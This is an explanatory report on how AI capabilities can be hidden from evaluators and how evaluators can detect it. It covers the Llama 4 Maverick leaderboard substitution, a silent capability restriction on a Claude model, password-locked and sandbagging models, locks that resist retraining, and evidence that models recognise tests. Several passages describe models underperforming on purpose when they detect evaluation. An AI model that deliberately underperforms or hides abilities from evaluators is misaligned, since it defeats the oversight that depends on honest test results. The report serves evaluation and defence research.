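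Ferrara's third condition fits key-unlocked devices poorly because it compares averages. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains the key, and the model solves 60% of hacking tasks with it and 5% without it. The average success rate in deployment is only 0.0055 percentage points higher than in the test, even though the device has hidden the entire ability from the evaluator. For a dangerous capability, it is more useful to compare the best result an evaluator could obtain with the best result anyone could obtain.

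### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta entered a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people to choose the better of two answers. The model briefly ranked second. The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. A few days later LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy and said Meta's interpretation of its submission policy had not matched what LMArena expected. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and revised the policy.

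Ferrara classifies this substitution as an engineered defeat device. Questions asked through the leaderboard went to one model, and people who used the released version got another. As is usual with defeat devices, the tested version performed better than the released one, since a higher leaderboard score is better.

Concealment is harder to establish. The word "Experimental" gave some notice that Meta's entry might not be the released product, though it did not explain how they differed. Meta clearly meant to enter a different model, but in its statement LMArena treated the episode as a misunderstanding of its rules and did not accuse the company of deceit. The substitution also inflated a ranking rather than hiding a dangerous ability from a safety evaluator. But it required no advanced technique, and outsiders could compare the two models only because Meta had released one and LMArena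 published answers from the other.

### Claude Fable 5's silent restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post said that requests in three areas would go to Opus 4.8 instead, and that users would be notified. The areas were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The 319-page system card described a fourth restriction that the launch post left out. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, when they asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips.

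Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but Willison (2026) and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserve the original wording. It named three possible methods:

- altering the prompt;
- applying steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal activity as it runs;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights, often as an addition to the model.

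Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Under the original restriction, the user would still have been talking to Fable 5, in a weakened form. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as a switch to a less capable model, but the original passage expressly ruled that out.

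Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. Its terms of service already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, and a technical restriction would also affect people willing to break those terms. These reasons explain why Anthropic restricted the model better than they explain why it did so silently. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* suggests a possible reason for hiding the restriction. People who try to get around a filter often refine their prompts by trial and error, and a visible block shows them at once that an attempt has failed, while a slightly worse answer gives them much less information. But the essay also raises the question of why Anthropic used visible blocks for hacking and biology, where misuse would seem more dangerous.

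Criticism came within hours, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while undermining everyone else's. A practical objection was that users could not report the mistakes of a silent restriction, and Anthropic had used such reports to make earlier filters more accurate. AI safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development, also could not tell whether the restriction affected them.

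Anthropic changed course the next day. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Users would now see when a flagged request was passed to Opus 4.8, and developers connecting their own software to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction and added a national security argument for it, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filter. Anthropic applies the same restriction to its newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

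Whether the original version met Ferrara's conditions depends partly on what an evaluator wanted to measure. The trigger was the subject of a request, so it did not single out tests. But requests on that subject made up a tiny share of ordinary traffic, and a test of AI research skills would consist largely of them, so the first condition holds for that kind of test. The third condition is less clear, because an evaluator and a customer who asked the same question would have received the same weakened help. A test of the public product would therefore have measured it correctly. The score would have been misleading only as a measure of the underlying weights, which Anthropic's staff were using extensively for research as Mythos 5.

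Under Ferrara's definition, concealment depends only on whether the company has declared the trigger. Anthropic had declared it in the system card, so the restriction falls outside the definition. But a general declaration is not enough for an evaluator, who could have read the card and still not known which answers the restriction had weakened, and so could not have corrected the score.

Nothing in Anthropic's statements suggests that it wanted to mislead evaluators, and its publication of the policy is evidence against such an intent. The silent restriction was therefore not a developer-inserted defeat device. However, it combined a detector for a sensitive subject with a hidden way to weaken the answers, and both would be useful for building such a device.

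### Which version outside evaluators tested

The restriction mattered most for METR, which assessed whether the new model could automate AI research. According to Anthropic, METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of which involved AI research and development. The snapshot solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR probably received the unrestricted model, because Anthropic had designed the silent restriction for Fable 5, and the results are consistent with this. But Anthropic does not say in its account of the test whether the restriction was active on the snapshot. METR also relied on a little extra information from Anthropic, and said it would need more time, more tests and more information from the company to make a more confident assessment.

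Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of early Mythos 5 checkpoints and whether a pre-release checkpoint would sabotage safety research. It tested Fable 5 to see whether attackers could get around the public version's hacking safeguards.

Another company, Andon Labs, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic notes that no request in this test was passed to Opus 4.8 and concludes that the results come entirely from the underlying model. That conclusion holds only if every intervention leaves a visible record, and the original restriction was designed not to leave one. Running vending machines is unlikely to have triggered that restriction, but it would be unsafe to reason the same way about a test of AI research skills.

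### When users can see the switch

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when the filter blocks a request, the user sees a notice and a label showing which model produced the answer. This does not meet Ferrara's second condition, because the system discloses every switch.

Visible switching still makes evaluation harder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. Readers can use either score if they know how Vals AI treated the blocked questions.

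Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, went further and separated the results. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. This correction was possible only because each switch had left a record. If the model had been silently weakened instead, the evaluators would have had only a blended score.

### Removing an ability

A developer can also make a model less dangerous for everyone, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. This requires no switch, because the model has the same weaker skills whoever uses it, and its lower test score reflects its lower performance in use. If the developer publishes the weights, an evaluator can also test the same file that users run. An evaluator could not tell from the score alone whether an ability was removed or hidden, since a defeat device could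 produce the same drop. The difference is whether the stronger ability is still in the model and whether anyone can bring it back.

### Low scores that nobody arranged

A low score can also come from the test itself. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to make a small language model train faster. Anthropic found that it had been running this test on whatever type of processor was available. When the company repeated the test on fixed hardware, the average speedup achieved by Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, rose from about 42 times to about 61 times. In the same test, Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, mainly because it usually stopped after one round of improvements. Its best attempts came close to the older model's best, so it seemed to have the ability.

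Weak elicitation can also produce a low score. Taken literally, Ferrara's conditions could cover this case, with "the user has better tools" as the property π. The difference is intent, since nobody arranged for the evaluator to have worse tools. This difference is less clear if the developer knows which tools work best and withholds this from the evaluator. The model would contain no device, but the developer would still be responsible for the misleading score.

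Sometimes a model has a switch that no developer inserted. Ferrara cites a 2024 Apollo Research study in which models deliberately did badly on mathematics tests to avoid losing an ability. Ferrara judges that this behaviour meets all three conditions, with signs of oversight as the trigger, and classifies it as strongly emergent. The behaviour arose in training without anyone aiming for it.

Anthropic noticed a milder tendency of this kind when testing for chemical and biological weapons risk. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

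An evaluator who saw only the scores could not distinguish such behaviour from a device the developer had installed. The developer holds the evidence that might tell them apart, such as training records.

### Verdicts on the cases

| Case | Location of the switch | Concealment | Gap that favours the company | Developer-inserted defeat device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | Substitution of another model | Partial: the entry's name included "Experimental" | Yes, a higher ranking | Arguable: Meta chose the substitution, but intent to mislead is unproven |
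| Claude Fable 5, original restriction | Serving system | Anthropic disclosed the policy but not each use of it | None for the public product; possible for the underlying weights | No, though a defeat device could use the same methods |
| Claude Fable 5, visible fallback | Serving system | None | Evaluators can identify and separate the affected answers | No |
| Removal of an ability in training | No switch | None | None: the ability is weaker in tests and in use | No |
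| Ordinary failure to draw out an ability | No switch | None | Possible, by accident | No |
| Model that underperforms of its own accord | Weights | Yes: the model does not reveal it | Yes, on a test for a dangerous capability | No: nobody inserted the behaviour |

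## How a capability can be hidden in a model's weights

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between possessing a capability and exhibiting it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs for a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the capability itself. For translating French words into English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

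A capability is hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that brings it out, so a developer may be able to use an ability that is hidden from an evaluator. This definition leaves out abilities that only further training can bring out. The omission matters for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can train them further.

It is often unclear whether a developer has removed an ability or only hidden it. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", training meant to erase dangerous knowledge, but Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work suggesting that many of these methods only hide it. People can often still get at the knowledge with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

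A model that improves after further training may have recovered a skill it already had or learned a new one. The amount of training can help show which happened. If a model fails most programming problems and then solves them after training on one worked example, it already had the ability to program.

### How password-locking works

To measure how well a recovery method works, researchers need a model they know has a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models for this purpose. These models perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model, which makes them a simple example of a key-unlocked device.

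The training uses answers from two models, called policies. The strong policy, π_strong, is good at the task. The weak policy, π_weak, is much worse at it. If x is a problem drawn from a collection 𝒟, y is an answer and pwd is the password, the training set is:

D_lock = {(x, y) : x ∼ 𝒟, y ∼ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : x ∼ 𝒟, y ∼ π_strong(x)}

The training set combines plain problems paired with weak answers and problems with a password before and after them paired with strong answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the whole set teaches one model to give strong answers when the prompt contains the password and weak answers otherwise.

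The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. In one variation, the model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation, and this lock was no harder to undo.

The researchers can use the password to measure the model's full ability, so they know how much a recovery method should restore. A real evaluator would not have this measurement.

### Recovery from a few examples

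The 2024 experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. These models, from DeepSeek and Mistral, are small and old by the standards of late 2026. For most tasks the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of the size. There were four main tasks:

- writing programs (3,837 problems);
- competition mathematics (12,500 problems);
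- explaining the mistake in a faulty program (3,726 cases);
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects (15,439 questions).

Greenblatt and colleagues used different problems to lock the models, unlock them and score the result. They unlocked the models by fine-tuning them on correct answers, without the password.

On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Its multiple-choice answers are single letters, which carry less information than a whole program and are easier to memorise.

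On three of the tasks, the models ended up close to the level they reached with the password. On the fourth, explaining mistakes, they stayed well below it, probably because the demonstrations were worse than the answers the models could give with the password. The evidence for this is that training on answers from the strong policy itself closed the gap.

Training on one locked skill usually unlocked others. A model locked on both programming and mathematics improved at both after training on either, even when each skill had its own password. On MMLU, the effect varied between subjects. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correct answers in general remain more salient to the model than correct answers in a particular subject such as biology. If that is right, an evaluator could train a model on harmless problems and then test it on dangerous ones. But the harmless skill may have to be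 locked too, since Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training on tasks where a model was not underperforming did not help.

All of this requires fine-tuning access. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their locks resist jailbreaks, and they consider the models a poor test of what clever prompting can recover.

### Recovery by reinforcement learning

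An evaluator who can recognise good answers but has none for the model to copy can use reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. In the simplest version that Greenblatt and colleagues found effective, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and they kept 64 of the best answers and trained the model on them. They repeated this 50 times. Each round made correct answers a little more common, so there were more to choose from in the next.

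Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided the weak policy that the locked model imitated was good enough. It did much worse in mathematics when the model imitated Pythia-1B, which solves very few such problems, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, there was nothing to reward. Training on a few mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

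One result suggests these locks were fragile. On two of the four tasks, training a locked model on a few of the weak policy's poor answers slightly raised its score. Those answers are very unlikely to have taught the model the skill, so almost any further training seems to have weakened the lock a little.

### Two other studies of hidden abilities

Also in 2024, van der Weij and colleagues introduced the term "sandbagging" to the study of AI evaluations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on research into AI "scheming", describes one of their experiments, in which they gave a model a standing instruction to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under ordinary instructions. Taylor and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models can adjust their performance to resemble a less capable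 system.

The hidden ability in that experiment was dangerous knowledge, and removing the instruction restored it. The weights had not changed, so a developer could use this method only where it can add instructions to the evaluator's prompt. Van der Weij and colleagues also trained models to underperform, which builds the mechanism for hiding an ability into the weights.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for recovering hidden capabilities. They hid models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions and to write programs. Some models had an ordinary password lock. Others were "circuit-broken", meaning that additional training had changed both their internal activity and their answers when the password was absent.

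Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise the findings in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover the multiple-choice ability, but only fine-tuning recovered the programming ability. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

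A later test on the models they released complicates that advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on four of them, all built from Mistral models. The results below are percentages of correct answers. A "base" model has learned only to predict text, and an "instruct" model has also learned to follow instructions.

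| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the opening words of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |

On the password-locked models, two simple kinds of prompt did much better than fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning results also varied widely from run to run. This seems to contradict the earlier studies, but the number of fine-tuning examples may explain the difference. In their main experiments on other models, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four questions, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple choice. If Niyigaba and colleagues used similarly few on the password-locked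 models, weak recovery would be consistent with the 2024 results. No single method did best on all four models, so an evaluator learns little from trying one method and seeing no improvement.

### Larger models and the shape of the lock

By 2026 researchers had repeated the basic result on larger models. Le and colleagues locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions, and fine-tuning recovered the ability in all of them. Taylor and colleagues found that a single correct demonstration restored full performance in locked models of 70 billion parameters. All of these models are still much smaller than the largest open models.

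Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, used a more realistic task, finding security flaws in computer code. Their unlocked model, with 35 billion parameters, found 71% of a set of hard flaws. With an ordinary password lock and no password, it reported fewer than 1%. They then tried to recover the rest:

- one solved example in the prompt raised the figure to 14%;
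- ten rounds of questioning by another model raised it to 39%;
- a short period of training on unrelated chat raised it to 31%;
- two training steps on a weaker model's answers to similar problems raised it to 61%.

The chat training removed more of the lock than the score suggests. It also damaged the unlocked model, which fell to 32%, so the lock had practically disappeared. The last result is more surprising. The weaker model found only about 8% of the hard flaws, so most of the answers in that training must have been wrong, yet training on them restored most of the ability.

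Two of the 2026 studies help explain why such locks fail so easily. Le and colleagues compared a model's internal activity with and without the password and found a direction in which it differed. They then ran the locked model without the password and shifted its activity along that direction, towards the unlocked value. Accuracy stayed low until the activity crossed a threshold, then rose sharply. Across the eleven models, this edit recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance without changing the weights.

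*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) traced the process through the layers of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A language model processes its input in a sequence of layers, each adding to the results of the one before. In the locked models, early layers added a signal to underperform, and a later layer combined that signal with the question to determine the answer. Correcting the signal at one layer between those points restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs. If the correction came too early, early layers could add the signal again, and if it came too late, the wrong answer stayed in place.

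In these models, the skill was intact, and a narrow mechanism blocked its use. In the circuit-broken models, by contrast, training had altered the whole internal state across many layers, and no correction at a single layer restored the skill.

An evaluator could not simply copy these edits, because both teams found the unlocked value for a password lock by running the model with the password, and someone who has the password doesn't need the edit. Le and colleagues say that a few examples of honest behaviour could replace the password. Niyigaba and colleagues worked without it. They partly recovered the ability by starting the model's answer for it, then used the partly recovered ability as a comparison to guide a small amount of training. The training reached about 52% on both password-locked models.

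The same kind of gate can respond to signs of a test. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer wrongly when its prompt indicated an evaluation. The model answered 85% of questions correctly without such a sign and 4% with one, even when the sign was worded in a way it had not seen before. The training put a test-triggered device in the weights, and the internal edit undid it just as thoroughly.

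### When evaluators cannot write a correct answer

Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations requires correct answers for it to copy. Evaluators can write these answers when they have the skill being tested. But some of the most important tests now measure skills at or beyond the limit of human expertise, and evaluators may have nobody who can write correct answers for those.

One substitute for high-quality training examples is a weaker model's answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an early Meta model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden level of performance, and more examples did not close the gap. They note that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A middling score after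 such training could reflect the quality of the examples rather than the limit of the model's ability.

The 2026 results are more encouraging. Finke and colleagues succeeded with a weaker model's answers, and they describe work by Ryd and colleagues that recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models. That work trained the models on a weaker model's answers, then used reinforcement learning with the weaker model as the judge. But in all these experiments the researchers knew how good the hidden ability was. If training raises a model's score from 5% to 40%, an evaluator without the password can't tell whether 40% is the model's full ability.

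Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations, but it does require a way to check answers. This is fairly easy in hacking, where a computer can test whether an attack works. In some areas of biology, checking an answer could require laboratory work that is too dangerous to do. The model also has to succeed occasionally, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a real locked model might succeed less often than theirs. They had trained each weak policy to imitate the strong one, so even their locked models made a recognisable attempt at the task.

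The strong ability may also have been unusually easy to bring out, because for most tasks the researchers gave the strong policy extra training on the task before the locked model learned to imitate it. An ability picked up in general training might be less prominent, and a few examples might not be enough to bring it out.

### Locks built to resist further training

A dishonest developer would know that evaluators might fine-tune its model, and it might counter this with techniques designed to stop people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. Greenblatt and colleagues mention Volkswagen in their introduction but say their experiments do not model a developer deliberately trying to hide capabilities from auditors. Taylor and colleagues likewise caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

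Recovery methods may also look more effective than they are because of how researchers make these models. They usually add the hidden behaviour to a finished model in a short round of fine-tuning. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the training method strongly affects how easily tools for examining a model's internals find such behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found a similar difference in very small models trained to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though all of them eventually unlocked with small amounts of data. This toy task is weak evidence about commercial models, but a commercial developer does control training from the start.

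Two teams have since tested locks that were harder to undo. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained 14-billion-parameter models to underperform in ways that withstood reinforcement learning, which had largely unlocked the 2024 models. Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly restored the ability, taking about 100 training steps in a programming test. The examples in that test came from a smaller model, and the researchers had filtered them for quality. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that full correct examples might not be available for a more dangerous skill.

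Finke and colleagues built a version of their flaw-finding model that kept withholding its findings through much more unrelated training than an ordinary password-locked model did, though it too eventually stopped withholding them. They had prepared it for most of the recovery methods they later used, and they expect that new or stronger methods may still work against it. A developer that knew in advance how evaluators planned to retrain its model could prepare it in a similar way.

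## Randomised and disguised tests through ordinary access

Many evaluators cannot retrain the model they are testing. Even with black-box access, they can learn more than they would from a single score by giving the model the same tasks under two sets of conditions, as researchers did when they compared cars in the laboratory and on the road.

### Open and disguised tests

The evaluator sends each task twice. One copy goes through the account the developer set up for the evaluation, so the developer knows it is a test. The other is worded like an ordinary customer's request and goes through an account the developer can't connect to the evaluator. A model without a defeat device should do about equally well on both copies. If it does much better on the disguised copies, something about the open test is lowering its performance.

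The comparison requires a second route to the model. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) study audits of software that makes decisions about people, such as hiring tools. They prove that an auditor with only one official interface cannot detect manipulation, because the company knows what result it needs and can return answers that produce it. Comparing those answers with ones from the public interface can expose the manipulation, even if the two sources don't match perfectly. In one simulation, the company altered 32% of the relevant answers, and the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting this when it used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks.

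That result depends on the company not recognising the auditor on the public interface too. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing network addresses and imitating ordinary users to make recognition harder. They also warn that auditors must work out for themselves how much the two interfaces normally differ. A company that supplied this figure could set it high enough to hide its own manipulation.

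A company can tailor results to an investigator, as Meta reportedly did with its library of advertisements. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search the library for scams. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators' searches returned fewer scam advertisements, though Meta had not introduced systematic screening for scams.

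### How many tasks the comparison needs

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks when its switch recognises a test and 70% when it doesn't. The switch always recognises the open test, so the score there is p₁ = 0.2. If the switch also recognises a share r of the disguised tasks, the score on those is a mixture of the two:

p₂ = 0.2r + 0.7(1 − r)

The number of tasks needed in each arm of the comparison is approximately:

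n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a model with no gap would cause a false alarm in 5% of such comparisons. Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a gap that exists. If the switch recognises half of the disguised tasks, p₂ is 0.45 and the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2475) / 0.25², or about 51.

| Disguised tasks the switch recognises | Score on disguised tasks | Gap from the open test | Tasks needed per arm |
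|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 | about 12 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.25 | about 50 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.05 | about 1,090 |
| 99% | 0.205 | 0.005 | about 101,000 |
| All | 0.20 | 0 | no number is enough |

The formula treats the two arms as separate samples. Using the same tasks in both usually reduces the number needed, but that number still rises nearly a hundredfold when the share of tasks that the switch fails to recognise as tests falls tenfold. An evaluator therefore gains more from a better disguise than from a longer test. A thousand difficult tasks would also be expensive, and might attract attention if they all came from a few new accounts.

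Small gaps are also hard to interpret. Rewording a task to look like a customer's request can make it a little easier or harder, and this alone could produce a difference of five percentage points. The evaluator can check for this by giving both versions to a model running on its own computers. If that model shows the same gap, the wording probably caused it.

A comparison that finds no gap rules out only some switches. With 1,090 tasks per arm, the evaluator in this example would probably have noticed a switch that missed 10% of the disguised tasks, but probably not one that missed 1%.

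### Spot checks for rare triggers

Disguise doesn't help against a key-unlocked device, because the evaluator would have to send the key by chance. If a trigger is present in a fraction f of inputs, the probability that n random probes include it at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a trigger is present in 1% of inputs, about 300 random probes give a 95% chance of hitting it. If it is present in one in 10,000, about 30,000 are needed. An automated test could run either number. But if the trigger is a string of 12 random letters, an evaluator guessing at random would need almost 300 quadrillion attempts for the same chance. The evaluator also has to notice that the answer has changed.

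Godinot and colleagues use a similar formula for a company that falsifies some of its answers during an audit. The auditor mixes in k check questions to which it already knows the honest answers, perhaps from having asked them through the public interface. If the company alters m of its n answers, and each check question has a probability q of looking like the rest, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is:

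1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

With 50 check questions and 5% of answers altered, the auditor has an 87% chance of catching the company if q is 0.8. If q is 0.1, the chance falls to 22%.

They also propose a way to hide which questions the audit uses. The company first locks in its answers to a large set of questions. The auditor then retrieves a random subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which entries someone is reading. A company that wants to look fair must therefore alter answers across the whole set, which often roughly doubled the chance of detection in the experiments. The protocol would be less effective against a developer hiding a dangerous skill, because that developer could weaken every answer in the set. The check questions from the public interface would still expose this, unless the developer had recognised those too.

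### Varying one cue at a time

A gap between open and disguised tests doesn't show which cue the switch responds to. Ferrara proposes a method for finding out, called Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing. The evaluator keeps the task fixed and varies five kinds of cue separately:

- the wording and format of the prompt, such as multiple-choice options;
- information outside the question, such as the interface it came through or the standing instructions before it;
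- signs of who is asking, such as a researcher or a corporate customer;
- the overall mix of inputs, which can look unlike normal traffic even if no single input does;
- signs that someone is monitoring or assessing the model.

The result is five numbers, each measuring how much one kind of cue changed the model's behaviour. A model without a defeat device should show small changes throughout. One large change and four small ones would suggest a switch and indicate its trigger. An evaluator could run this test through a public interface, without seeing the weights.

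Ferrara presents the method as a research proposal and reports no experiment that validates it. Ferrara acknowledges that it would miss a switch that responds to a sixth kind of cue and would not reveal how a switch works inside the model. Cues can also combine. For example, if exam-style wording and the evaluator's account can each trip the switch alone, removing only one changes nothing, and the evaluator could wrongly rule out both.

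It may also be too optimistic to expect only small changes in honest models. Ferrara cites a 2026 study by Chaudhary in which specially optimised context lowered some leading models' scores on standard tests by up to 94 percentage points, although nobody had installed a switch in them. Evaluators need to know how much ordinary models vary under the same treatment before they can interpret a large change.

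### How well models recognise tests

The sample sizes above depend on how often a switch would detect a disguised test. Researchers have not measured this for developers' switches, but they have measured how well language models can tell tests from real use. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

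Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores in that study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. The 12 models that Li and colleagues tested on 746 newer transcripts scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

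Those figures depend on the method used. Li and colleagues found that the questions that best revealed one model's ability to recognise tests could work badly on another, so they chose a separate set for each model. They also found that 11.25% of the variation in the models' ratings depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts, which ideally would have no effect.

Larger models also seem to be better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability followed a consistent mathematical relationship with size in several families of open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used internal activity to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

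Ordinary tests are easier to spot than these averages suggest. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared tests with real ChatGPT conversations, which the researchers could use because they worked at OpenAI. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

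A switch with the same accuracy would make anonymous accounts almost useless for standard test questions. If it recognised 98.9% of those questions, an evaluator in the earlier example would need about 84,000 tasks per arm. But the switch would also weaken the model in about one real conversation in 20. Many of the false alarms in the OpenAI study came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork, and these users might well notice the drop in quality.

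These studies measure what a model can detect when asked directly, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what it would detect unprompted. A developer's switch could do better, because the developer can train a dedicated detector and knows which account sent each request. But the models in these studies saw whole transcripts, including the answers, whereas a switch has to act while the conversation is still under way.

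### Making tests look like real use

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled at most about 14% of these replays as tests, no more than 2.6 times its rate for real conversations. At that rate, fewer than 20 tasks per arm would reveal the gap in the earlier example.

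Outsiders cannot get OpenAI's private conversations, so the study also tested WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates of each model's misbehaviour rate from replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to be useful, though a developer could recognise conversations from a public collection. The bigger limitation for this purpose is that the study measured everyday misbehaviour. In ordinary conversations, users seldom ask a model to do anything that would reveal a dangerous skill, and according to the study, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

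Work with tools is harder to imitate, because files and programs must respond as they would in reality. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate those responses for coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a GPT-5.4-based judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. An outside evaluator would rarely have any of these for a developer's real customers.

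Invented scenarios still look much less real. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked with Petri, a tool in which one model tests another for bad behaviour by playing the user and simulating the surroundings. They asked the tested model to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the test transcript half the time.

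The first method was to produce several versions of each message from the simulated user, ask a copy of the tested model how to make them more realistic, and keep the best. The test's win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The second method was to place the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools matched those of a real session. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, but the models could still pick out most of the tests.

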